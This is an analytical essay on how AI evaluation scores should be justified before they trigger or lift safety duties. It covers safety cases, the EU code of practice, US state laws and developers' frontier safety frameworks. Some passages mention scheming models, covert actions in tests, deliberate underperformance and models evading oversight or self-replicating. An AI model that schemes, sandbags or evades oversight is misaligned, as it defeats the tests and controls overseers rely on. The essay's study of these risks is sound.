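The template's sample evidence only weakly supports the second claim. In the example, the model "did not score higher" than the apprentice baseline, but the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 8.6 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from the model being 7 points ahead to the apprentices being 27 points ahead. With the same success rates, it would take more than 140 networks on each side to exclude a gap of zero.

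The fourth claim is doubtful because a model that gets stuck halfway through an attack may still do the half that a novice can't. A trial with novices would be much better backing than any score from testing the model alone, although the biology trial by Hong and colleagues shows how many people such a trial needs.

Inability arguments also work only for a limited time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would probably depend on them and that they would stop working once models crossed dangerous capability thresholds. This has begun to happen. OpenAI can't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. For these dangers, both companies have to base their safety arguments on their safeguards. Those arguments still use scores, now from tests of the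 safeguards, and someone has to show that the scores mean what the developer says they mean.

### A score argument as a branch

A safety case is about a system in a particular setting, whereas a validity argument is about what a score means and how people should act on it. The two overlap where a developer substitutes a test for the real danger. In the template, much of the reasoning for that substitution is in a side-claim that the test is representative. A validity argument can replace this side-claim with a branch of separate claims for scoring, generalisation and extrapolation, each with its own evidence and defeaters. The claim at the top of the branch, such as that the model is worse than apprentices at attacking small companies, then becomes a sub-claim of the safety case.

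Parts of this branch can be reused across models. If a regulator runs the same hacking test on 20 models, evidence that the practice networks resemble real ones has to be gathered only once, as long as neither changes much. Evidence about elicitation and leaked test items has to be gathered again for each model.

Kane's decision step fits less neatly into a safety case. Goemans and colleagues assume that someone else has already weighed the benefits and decided how much risk is acceptable, and they leave benefits out of their own analysis. They state the acceptable level in words because they think a number would imply more precision than anyone has. A safety case of this kind can support the claim that a model is safe enough without a duty. It can't show that the duty is worth the burden when the model is harmless, which is half of the expected-cost rule. If a faulty grader inflates a score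 and a harmless model needs extra safeguards as a result, the system is no less safe, so a reviewer of the safety case has little reason to object. The company or regulator that made the rule should therefore justify the cut score separately.

British safety law requires risks to be kept "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that whoever is responsible for a risk may stop reducing it when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This principle helps to decide how many safeguards are enough, but it doesn't determine what a score of 60% should trigger.

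The two arguments can also fail separately. If the hacking test is worthless, a safety case may still hold because of its evidence about safeguards, but an exemption that depended only on the score loses its justification. A safety case can also fail when the hacking score is valid, for example if the developer overlooked biological weapons.

### What recent work would change

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but too little of the practice behind it. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases mostly begin when the model is finished, and then rest on a failure to find anything wrong with it. In aviation or nuclear power, the case grows with the system from the first designs until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights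 are only one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues would start by listing hazards, then record what the developer did about each one, what risk remains and who accepted it. Their own example, written in GSN, covers biological and similar weapons and deceptive models, and requires evidence from development, deployment and the period after release.

The criticism applies directly to scores. A developer that removed weapons research from its training data has reason to expect a low score before running the test, and this lowers the starting probability of danger.

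Feakins and colleagues are less careful with test results. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research as an argument that a training method can cut "the risk of scheming" from over 10% to under 1%. (Scheming means secretly pursuing aims the developers don't share.) But those percentages measure how often models acted covertly in tests. Reading them as the risk in real use assumes that models behave the same way outside the tests, and models that recognise a test may not. Following good engineering practice in a safety case therefore doesn't ensure that anyone has checked what its scores mean.

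The comparison with aircraft also has limits. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that traditional safety cases assume a precise specification, a stable design and known ways of failing. Developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training, so its safety case has to rely more on tests than an engine's would.

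Lee and colleagues address this situation by sorting claims, arguments and evidence into types and combining them into templates for common problems. Their treatment of comparative arguments is the most useful for scores. When there is no agreed right answer, developers often argue that a new system is no worse than an existing one, but the existing system may never have had to be proven safe. The EU code's exemption for models that score no higher than an accepted reference model is an argument of this kind, and it is only as good as the evidence about the reference model. Lee and colleagues also want to link claims to live measurements, because a score applies only to the version tested and a supplier may update a model without telling the companies that built products on it.

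Even a complete safety case may be no use to a decision-maker who doesn't understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that people now make safety decisions in a hurry, and that AI can write a coherent case that nobody has thought through. They propose that decision-makers write a "Personal Understanding Statement", a small safety case for the claim that they understand enough to decide. Its evidence would come from tests of whether they can explain, challenge and revise the case, reason with it and predict from it. Decision-makers would also state what they don't understand and whether it matters.

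A second document, the "Understanding Basis", includes a search for simplifications that are false but accurate enough for the decision. One example is treating grouped test items as independent, which does little harm unless the score is close to the cut score.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write its code, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the decision, the system and the safety case. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the researchers played the roles themselves and nobody took the tests of understanding they designed. One easy test would be to ask the executive who approves a release what score would have made them refuse.

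### How developers use safety cases now

The UK's AI Security Institute began a research programme on safety cases in 2024. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases can help show decision-makers that a system is safe. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their policies. Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, calls for an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind has published a safety case about scheming, which outside researchers have since reviewed.

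OpenAI has moved towards the practice more gradually. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* described a policy under which an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards before advising on release. In September 2026, the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

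On November 18, OpenAI described its safeguards for each stage from training to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the grounds for going ahead are insufficient.

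Some of the tests behind these reviews can serve as scores that trigger decisions. Before staff can use a model outside its isolated research environment, OpenAI tests it for specific failures, such as getting round security restrictions. It also replays records of past work with Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. Once the model passes, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. A safety case for this step would need a warrant that good behaviour in replayed coding sessions carries over to live work with much wider access. OpenAI could back this warrant by comparing earlier models' replay results with the misbehaviour its monitors later detected in those models.

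## Proposals to require such arguments for AI

Developers who write safety cases mostly choose for themselves which assumptions about their tests to defend. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have suggested ways to make them defend more. Some only give advice on how to read a score, while others want regulation that stops development if a developer can't justify its tests.

OpenAI has also asked for binding national rules with capability tiers, independent assessment and evaluation before deployment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Someone would have to decide from test results which tier a model belongs in. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an earlier OpenAI proposal, points out that the company described how federal rules would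 override state ones in far more detail than it described the methods of measurement, the thresholds or the assessors.

### Declaring what a test assumes

The most demanding proposal, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), is also one of the oldest. It argues that if regulation relies on AI evaluations, developers should have to identify and justify the main assumptions behind them. Developers would publish these justifications, and outside reviewers would check them.

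Tests of an existing model rest on three main assumptions. *Comprehensive threat modelling* means that the evaluators have thought of every important way the model could do serious harm. *Proxy task validity* means that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous activity they stand for. *Adequate capability elicitation* means that the evaluators got the model to perform about as well as anyone else could. A developer whose model broke into only 10 of 50 practice networks would need all three assumptions to conclude that the model is no danger to small companies.

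Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for forecasts of what future models will be able to do. Developers depend on such forecasts whenever they set a safety margin, because they assume that progress won't suddenly speed up between tests.

They think many of these assumptions can't currently be justified well. They would still require a halt to development if the tests show unacceptable danger or if the developer hasn't adequately justified the assumptions. This gives developers a strong reason to improve their tests. But a regulator that applied the rule strictly today might have to halt work on many harmless models, because an unjustified assumption doesn't always make danger likely enough to warrant such a drastic step. A milder rule would instead keep whatever duty the score was supposed to lift.

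The three assumptions also matter mainly when a score is low. A developer that disputes a high score is more likely to object that a faulty grader inflated it or that the resulting duty would prevent little harm. A complete validity argument has to address those objections too.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues' *Measurement to Meaning* offers a more general procedure. Anyone who wants to make a claim from a score decides whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct, states the claim explicitly, and then checks whether the evidence supports it. In an example from Stanford HAI, high scores on standardised maths tests are reasonable evidence that a model can serve as a calculator.

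Decision-makers check the evidence by asking whether the test covers all the relevant cases, agrees with an established measure, captures the intended construct and gives results that hold in other settings. They also ask what will happen when people act on the score. Stanford HAI applies these questions to three claims about GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. The evidence mostly supports the claim that a high-scoring model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A claim about specialised scientific questions in general would need evidence from other subjects and open-ended answers, and a claim about general reasoning has little support. These assessments are the researchers' subjective judgements, but anyone who disagrees can identify which question they would answer differently.

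The brief also recommends legally requiring developers to state, before an AI system goes into use in a critical area such as healthcare, which capability claims their evaluations support and why the evaluations are valid evidence for those claims. The brief doesn't specify what should happen if this justification is weak, but *Measurement to Meaning* recommends deciding in advance how much risk is tolerable, demanding stronger evidence where a mistake would do more harm, and publishing the decision with its reasons.

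Stanford HAI is mostly concerned with companies that exaggerate what their models can do. A company facing an obligation may prefer to understate what its model can do, but the procedure works just as well for the claim that a model can't help a novice make a weapon.

Researchers can also put pressure on companies without a law. Caban would treat an agent's benchmark result as incomplete if it lacks figures for grader agreement or reasons for the choice of metric. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' safety policies partly on whether they state the assumptions their assurance processes depend on. One policy earned 10% on this item for requiring evaluations to include a statement of any concerns about their validity.

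### A validity case with set consequences

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a document called a "Validity Case" for AI systems that judge people. Of the proposals, this is the closest to a full validity argument. An institution would have to state what it claims to know about someone, show that the evidence supports the claim, rely on the claim only as far as the evidence allows, and let people challenge the result.

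Suppose an employer wants to automatically reject applicants who a model predicts will leave within a year, and its managers interpret a low score as a lack of diligence. The model has predicted well for past employees, but this doesn't establish that it works for applicants the firm would never have hired, that early leavers lack diligence, or that rejecting them improves recruitment. Mukundan and colleagues would require the employer to withdraw the claim about diligence and wait for evidence on the other two points before rejecting anyone automatically.

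If the assessor finds that the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. If the claim makes sense but the evidence is too weak, the institution must find more evidence, narrow the use or stop relying on the claim. If the evidence supports only a limited use, the institution may use the claim only in that way and must monitor the use. If new evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend its use and reconsider past decisions. These graduated responses seem more practical than halting use whenever a justification is inadequate.

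Before a regulator could use these proposals for dangerous capabilities, they would need one addition, a rule for which outcome applies when there is no valid score. If an employer may not rely on a score, the applicant avoids a rejection based on it. But if a developer may not rely on a low hacking score, it is unclear whether the model needs extra safeguards. Without that rule, a developer could escape a duty by running a bad test.

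### Standards in Europe and purchasing law in America

A regulator could instead set standards for the tests themselves. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, propose a body of independent researchers within the institutions that the EU's AI Act created. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) Its standards would promote four qualities:

- **Internal validity:** the results are true in the test setting and don't come from flaws in the method.
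- **External validity:** the results are a good guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere.
- **Reproducibility:** the same data, code and conditions give consistent results.
- **Portability:** other organisations can easily run the test on their own equipment.

Meta's tests of Llama 3 show a failure of external validity. Meta checked whether the model complied with harmful requests, but not what it would do after someone removed its safeguards, which is cheap to do with a model anyone can download.

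The taskforce would update its standards regularly, perhaps every year, approve outside evaluators, and audit evaluations before and after a model's release. Developers would document their elicitation methods and the hours they spent, and give the taskforce access to versions without safeguards. Paskov and colleagues warn that standards could create a false sense of security, or so much extra work that new evaluators stay out of the field. Another limitation is that the four qualities cover scoring, generalisation and extrapolation but not the decision.

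Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that the US government already has much of the legal authority it needs to evaluate the AI it uses. Federal agencies must set performance goals and plan evaluations of their programmes. Procurement rules let them test what they buy and require contractors to keep evidence that a product meets the contract, which puts the burden of proof on the seller. Ho and colleagues want independent evaluators to check that evidence, and randomised trials for the highest-stakes systems.

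One such trial, with Colorado's labour department, tested an AI tool that helped staff establish the facts in benefit claims. Staff liked the tool, but it didn't save them time compared with the control group. A benchmark or a survey of users could easily have missed this.

These laws are a good basis for demanding evidence about a product that an agency is buying, but they don't cover a developer's decision to continue training a model that it hasn't offered to the government. Agencies can also choose convenient measures. The Department of Homeland Security reported beating every target for a system that screens travellers and cargo, but none of the targets concerned accuracy or false alarms.

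### How the proposals compare

The table runs roughly from advice to the strictest legal duty.

| Proposal | Who writes the argument | Inferences it must cover | Who reads it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaudeen and colleagues | Anyone making a claim from a score | From test coverage to the effects of using the score | Decision-makers, experts and outside auditors | They narrow the claim or collect more evidence |
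| Stanford HAI | The developer | From the evaluation to the stated capability claim | Policymakers | Not specified |
| Paskov and colleagues | The taskforce writes standards and developers document their tests | Scoring, generalisation and extrapolation | The taskforce | No fixed consequence, though EU regulators could act on the results |
| Ho and colleagues | The seller supplies evidence | From test results to benefits in actual use | The agency and independent evaluators | Depends on the contract and the agency |
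| Mukundan and colleagues | The provider and the institution using the system | From data to claim, and from claim to decision | An assessor, with access to reasons for the people affected | The institution narrows, withdraws or suspends its use |
| Barnett and Thiergart | The developer | Coverage of threats, extrapolation, elicitation and forecasts | Outside reviewers and the public | Development halts |

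All of these proposals require evidence that fits a particular claim, and a good score alone is not enough for any of them. They differ most on what should happen when the argument is weak. They give little guidance on how to set a cut score based on the consequences of each kind of error.

### A one-page template

The template below is a synthesis, and nobody has proposed it in this form. The invented entries use the earlier example, in which a model broke into 32 of 50 practice networks and the developer's policy restricts the model's release once it scores 60%.

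| Entry | Claim or choice | Evidence or reason | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Breaking into a typical small company's network without human help | The policy names this ability | Many attackers trick staff, which the test leaves out |
| Context of use | This version of the model, with these tools; without a valid score, the restriction applies | Customers will get the same version and tools | Customers can add better tools |
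| Scoring | The correct score is 64% | Experts regraded a sample of records | The model could read some files without breaking in |
| Generalisation | The model would score between 51% and 77% on similar networks | A second run on new networks gave a similar score | Some networks were in the training data |
| Extrapolation | The model can break into real small companies | People who do well on the test also succeed on real networks | Real companies have staff who notice intruders |
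| Decision | Release only to vetted customers | Vetting keeps most attackers out | Anyone can download an equally capable model |
| Cut score and error costs | Restrict at 60%; a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a needless restriction | People only just skilled enough to attack small companies score 60% | Dangerous models can score below 60% by chance |
| Expiry date | Six months after the test | Tools for AI models improve quickly | Much better tools arrive sooner |
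| Conditions for reopening | A new version, a very different score from another team, or a real attack using the model | Each could break a step above | Other teams can't get access to the model |

The four inferences come from Kane, and the defeaters come from Toulmin's rebuttals. The construct entry follows *Measurement to Meaning*. The context of use draws on the Validity Case and on *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which recommends that developers tell reviewers what decision a claim supports, which system and setting it covers, and how they chose their thresholds. The conditions for reopening are adapted from the Validity Case's list of changes that require a new validation. The fixed expiry date, the default when there is no valid score, and the explicit ratio of the harms from each type of error are additions to the proposals.

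Writing down the error costs can expose a badly placed cut score. In the example, the developer considers a model dangerous if its true success rate is at least 60%. With a cost ratio of 20, the restriction should apply whenever the chance of danger is above 4.8%. But a model that breaks into 29 of the 50 networks scores 58% and is not restricted, even though someone with no prior view of its true rate should put the chance that it is dangerous at more than one in three. To match the developer's costs, the cut score should be 50%. With 200 networks, it could be about 55%, because chance affects the score less on a larger test.

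An expiry date matters most when a low score exempts a developer from a duty. The score becomes weaker evidence as people find better ways to use the same model, so the exemption should lapse unless the developer tests again. A high score doesn't go out of date in this way, but the case for the restriction it triggers can weaken if equally capable models become available to everyone.

The entries also have to fit together. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) warns that inferences that are sound separately may not form a sound chain. Suppose the developer tests a model without safeguards but takes its evidence for extrapolation from an earlier version with safeguards. Both studies may be good, but together they don't support a conclusion about either version. The paper also recommends reporting mixed findings separately, so that a precise score doesn't obscure an unsupported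 step.

Below the table, the writer should state what the score does not support and any remaining disagreement. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting AI evaluations, includes both and also ties conclusions to decision criteria fixed before the test. The evidence would go in attachments, and developers using the same test could share much of it. That would help with the problem, described in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026), of getting meaningful information about risk without overburdening developers.

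A completed page can still show that a score isn't ready for use. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme that rates the maturity of AI agents, sets out all four of Kane's inferences and acknowledges that it has evidence for only parts of two of them, scoring and generalisation. No independent panel of experts has yet reviewed the capabilities it rates. A regulator could see from this that the ratings can't yet justify a legal duty, and could tell which studies are needed first.

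## What AI rules and company policies now ask of a score

Developers already have to supply some of the entries in this template. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the fullest requirements. Under it, developers must show that their tests are valid and explain why a model's risks are acceptable. American state laws and the companies' own policies leave much more to the developer.

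### The European code of practice

Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which came out in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers who sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed all of it, xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement, and August 2027 for older models.

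The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, three of the four qualities that Paskov and colleagues proposed. Its definitions are similar to theirs, except that internal validity also requires results to be as accurate as scientifically possible. Developers can show internal validity with large enough samples, repeat runs under varied conditions, precautions against leaked test items and close reading of the records.

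Internal validity and reproducibility cover most of what Kane's scoring and generalisation steps need. External validity corresponds to extrapolation, but the chapter's advice on it is thinner. It suggests that developers document the test environment, how diverse it is and how it differs from the real world. A developer with 50 practice networks could therefore write only that none of them has staff who notice intruders, which would identify a defeater without answering it.

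The elicitation standard is stricter, requiring developers to use state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk of underestimating the model, including when it deliberately underperforms. They must at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model and give the model the tools it will have in its expected use. For example, if criminals would build special software to help a model attack small companies, testers must build software that is about as good. The chapter says that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations and that engineers should look for bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores.

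Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' reports against this standard. The reported methods include flexible token limits in cyber tests and five attempts per question in some tests on weapons. Such reports show that testers made an effort, but a reader can't tell from them whether a determined attacker would do better.

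Before releasing a model, the developer must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. The report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describe how the company decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold (its defeaters). If one of these conditions occurs, or if new developments seriously undermine the external validity of the tests, the developer must update the report.

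The report must also include all relevant test results, an account of how testers elicited and scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Five won't reveal much about a grader: if it makes a mistake on one answer in ten, five random answers will contain no mistakes 59% of the time.

Developers mostly control the decision step. Each developer defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based at least partly on capabilities, and explains how using them keeps risk acceptable. The chapter doesn't specify where a tier should begin. It also doesn't require the developer to compare the harm of missing a danger with the burden of a needless duty, so it has the same gap as a safety case that leaves out benefits.

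Independent outside evaluators must test the model too, with two exceptions. A developer may go without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but couldn't appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks. A developer may also go without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one.

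### When a low score lifts obligations

A low benchmark score can't earn this exemption alone. For each risk, the developer must meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur than with the reference model.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on every relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference between the models, such as in their design or safeguards, could materially increase the risk.

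The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

If a model qualifies, its developer can be exempt from outside evaluation before release and from giving independent evaluators free access afterwards. The developer may also be able to skip six-monthly updates to the Model Report and the publication of a summary. It still has to submit the report, with a justification of how both models meet the criteria.

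Despite the word "lightweight", the benchmarks behind an exemption must follow the chapter's rules on validity and elicitation, which don't apply to the quick automated checks developers can run during training. The rules therefore call for evidence for scoring, generalisation and extrapolation, but in practice a developer could go through the criteria one by one without explaining why equal scores on these benchmarks mean equal danger. A proper argument would have to show that the benchmarks cover the skills that matter for the risk, and that testers tried as hard with the new model as with the old one.

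It would also have to show that the reference model was safe. A model can serve as a reference if it has been through the full risk assessment or if it was on the market before the chapter came out. In the second case, the developer only needs to know the model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A model that nobody had tested thoroughly could meet that standard.

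The margin of error greatly affects which models qualify. Suppose there are three benchmarks of 200 questions each, the reference model's true success rate is 50% on all of them, and chance affects each result independently. The figures below are for two new models, one exactly as capable as the reference model and one with a true success rate of 55%.

| Excess over the reference score that counts as negligible | Chance that an equally capable model passes all three | Chance that the more capable model passes all three |
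|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 0.5% |
| Up to 5 points | 62% | 14% |

Most equally safe models would fail with no allowance, while one in seven of the more capable models would pass with an allowance of five points. Longer benchmarks would better separate the equally safe models from the more capable ones. The chapter gives no figure for the allowance. Under its instructions, developers also add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, which would make the exemption harder to get. Anyone who claims the exemption should have to state and defend both the allowance and the safety margin.

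Small gains could also add up, as they could in Anthropic's comparisons between successive models. The chapter doesn't clearly prevent a model that qualified for the exemption from becoming the reference for the next one, so developers should also compare every model with the original reference.

A more basic problem is that the exemption removes the outside testers who might have found that the developer's elicitation was poor. The AI Office can still read the justification, but it would have to spot the poor elicitation from the developer's account.

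### Popular benchmarks and loss of control

A developer that wanted this exemption for loss of control, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, would get little help from well-known benchmarks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six of them by a list of capabilities and tendencies taken from the code. Most of the six, such as MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, tested general knowledge and reasoning, while one tested social bias and one tested truthfulness. On a sample of 597 questions that experts had labelled, the model's chance-corrected agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities.

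Prandi and colleagues count 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total, as relevant to loss of control in some way. Of these, 813 are about misalignment with human intent, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. That leaves 31 questions on other aspects of loss of control. Five questions concern autonomy, and none test whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research.

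The zeros are credible but not very surprising, because nobody designed MMLU to detect self-replication. The researchers left out coding benchmarks and the specialised tests that groups such as METR run, though they acknowledge that companies use such tests. The percentages deserve less weight than the zeros, because the total appears to include about 100,000 practice questions that come with MMLU for training models and are not part of the test.

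The study therefore shows that a developer can't support a claim about loss of control with the general benchmarks that companies report most often. It doesn't show that there are no tests for these abilities. The specialised tests are a better basis for such a claim, but many are confidential, which makes a written argument for them more necessary for outsiders.

### Deciding which models the AI Act covers

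Benchmark results can also affect whether a developer has these obligations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the AI Act currently treats a model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk using criteria in an annex to the Act, which include benchmark results.

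The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Benchmarks are fairly good evidence of how a model ranks against others. But a designation also implies that the model could do serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or safety, and a high rank is much weaker evidence of that. The Act calls for "appropriate" methods but doesn't set out an argument connecting a score to the potential for such harm, although courts can review a designation.

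That omission could soon matter more. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have the heavier obligations. They warned that hundreds of models may exceed the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to explore alternatives, including thresholds that consider capabilities. With such thresholds, benchmark scores would probably decide more cases. Yet the Commission's own researchers have warned against trusting benchmarks too much. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 critical studies and found recurring problems with construct validity and with developers gaming the results.

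### State laws and NIST's draft

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set capability thresholds, assess whether a model has reached them and choose safeguards in response. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for both laws.

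Because of that origin, the laws mainly turn voluntary policies into compulsory disclosures. California requires a developer to follow its own framework, but the developer may comply even if that framework is based on a poor test. Neither state requires a developer to show that a particular score supports the decision based on it.

NIST, the US standards agency, has worked more on method. In August, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced its draft four-stage procedure for designing an assessment. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation assembles a set of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. Linking each test to a concept could help developers define a construct before they choose a benchmark.

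*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) describes the procedure as starting from the organisation's own objectives. That suits a hospital choosing software better than a developer whose score could impose a duty, since the developer's objectives may include avoiding that duty. Organisations can use the procedure as they see fit. Comments on the draft closed in October. NIST also has a draft on automated benchmarks, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* states that consistent practices to support validity "are only beginning to emerge".

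### How three companies justify a determination

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, comes closest to the language of validity arguments. It recommends that a developer whose models reach a threshold make "a strong argument" that the models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic addresses this recommendation to the whole industry and doesn't promise to follow it if competitors don't. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

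The recommended argument covers safety after a model has reached a threshold. The policy is less definite about how to determine whether a model has reached one. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will decide this. That is honest, and it avoids tying the company to tests that soon become too easy for models, as happened with its biology tests, but it also lets the company choose the evidence after seeing the results. The company's Risk Reports are meant to explain its reasoning, including whether a model's benefits justify its risks, so they address part of the decision step that the European code leaves out.

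The threshold for automated AI research has a more exact definition. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. An earlier wording left it unclear what had to double, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress means 81-fold growth, which researchers might not achieve by doing twice as much work.

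This part of the threshold depends on observed progress, so it needs much less extrapolation than a test score, but it still needs a good estimate. Even if METR's October estimate of Anthropic's pace used the same baseline as the policy, its interval of 1.3 to 3 times would include values on both sides of the threshold.

OpenAI relies more on a committee, its Safety Advisory Group. Its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, provides for automated tests with "indicative" thresholds, followed where necessary by "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming or trials with people. The group then judges from a report whether the model has reached the High or Critical level. The deep dives can supply evidence for extrapolation, but the framework doesn't tie the two levels to fixed scores, as the Astra decision showed.

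The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework makes more use of cut scores, as alert thresholds. After an alert, the company assesses the model further, and if it concludes that the model has reached the critical level, a safety case has to support the release. An outsider can therefore know that a test triggered further assessment, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's cyber result did, but the decision that a model is still below the critical level depends on the company's judgement.

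All three companies have signed the European code, so in their European reports they must justify why they consider a risk acceptable, even where their own policies are vague. The code requires measurable tiers, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reluctance to name tests in advance. Anthropic says it will use separate documents where regulations require more than its policy does.

The table lists what each instrument requires or promises for each of Kane's inferences.

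| Instrument | Scoring | Generalisation | Extrapolation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Model Report | Methods, results and sample outputs | Adequate samples and repeatable results | Evidence of external validity, with little guidance on how much | Developer justifies its own risk tiers |
| EU code, similarly safe models | Same validity rules | Same rules, plus a margin for error | "Relevant" benchmarks and no known differences that raise risk | The code fixes which duties fall away |
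| AI Act designation | "Appropriate" methods | Not specified | Not specified | The Act fixes the duties that follow |
| California and New York laws | Not specified | Not specified | Developer describes how it assesses thresholds | Developer describes how it chooses safeguards |
| NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft | Organisation chooses tests and tools | Left to the organisation | Organisation links tests to concepts | Left to the organisation |
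| Anthropic's policy | No tests fixed in advance | No tests fixed in advance | Reasoning in Risk Reports | Risks weighed against benefits |
| OpenAI's framework | Automated tests with indicative thresholds | No fixed standard | Deep dives where necessary | Safety Advisory Group advises |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Tests with alert thresholds | No fixed standard | Further assessment after an alert | Safety case once a model reaches a critical level |

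## How toxicology validates a test before regulators rely on it

The European code requires developers to show that their tests are valid, but it gives little guidance on how much evidence is enough. Chemical regulators have a more definite procedure. Before they rely on a new laboratory test, its developers usually have to show that other laboratories get the same results, and that those results match the chemicals' known effects on animals or people.

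### Why chemical regulators need validated tests

A test result can decide whether a chemical needs a hazard label. The United Nations' labelling system puts chemicals that cause skin allergies (sensitisers) in Category 1, with strong sensitisers in 1A and the others in 1B. Manufacturers have good reason to contest hazard labels, and the EU's label for titanium dioxide, a white pigment, led to a court case.

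In 1981 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which now has 38 member countries, adopted a legally binding decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a company follows an OECD test guideline and good laboratory practice, other member countries have to accept its data. *Updates to OECD Guidance Document 34 on Validation* (Kovatch, 2024) summarizes the rule as "Tested once, accepted everywhere". Countries can still decide which data they require and what to conclude from them, but they can't make the company repeat the test by another method. A bad guideline could therefore mislead regulators in dozens of countries.

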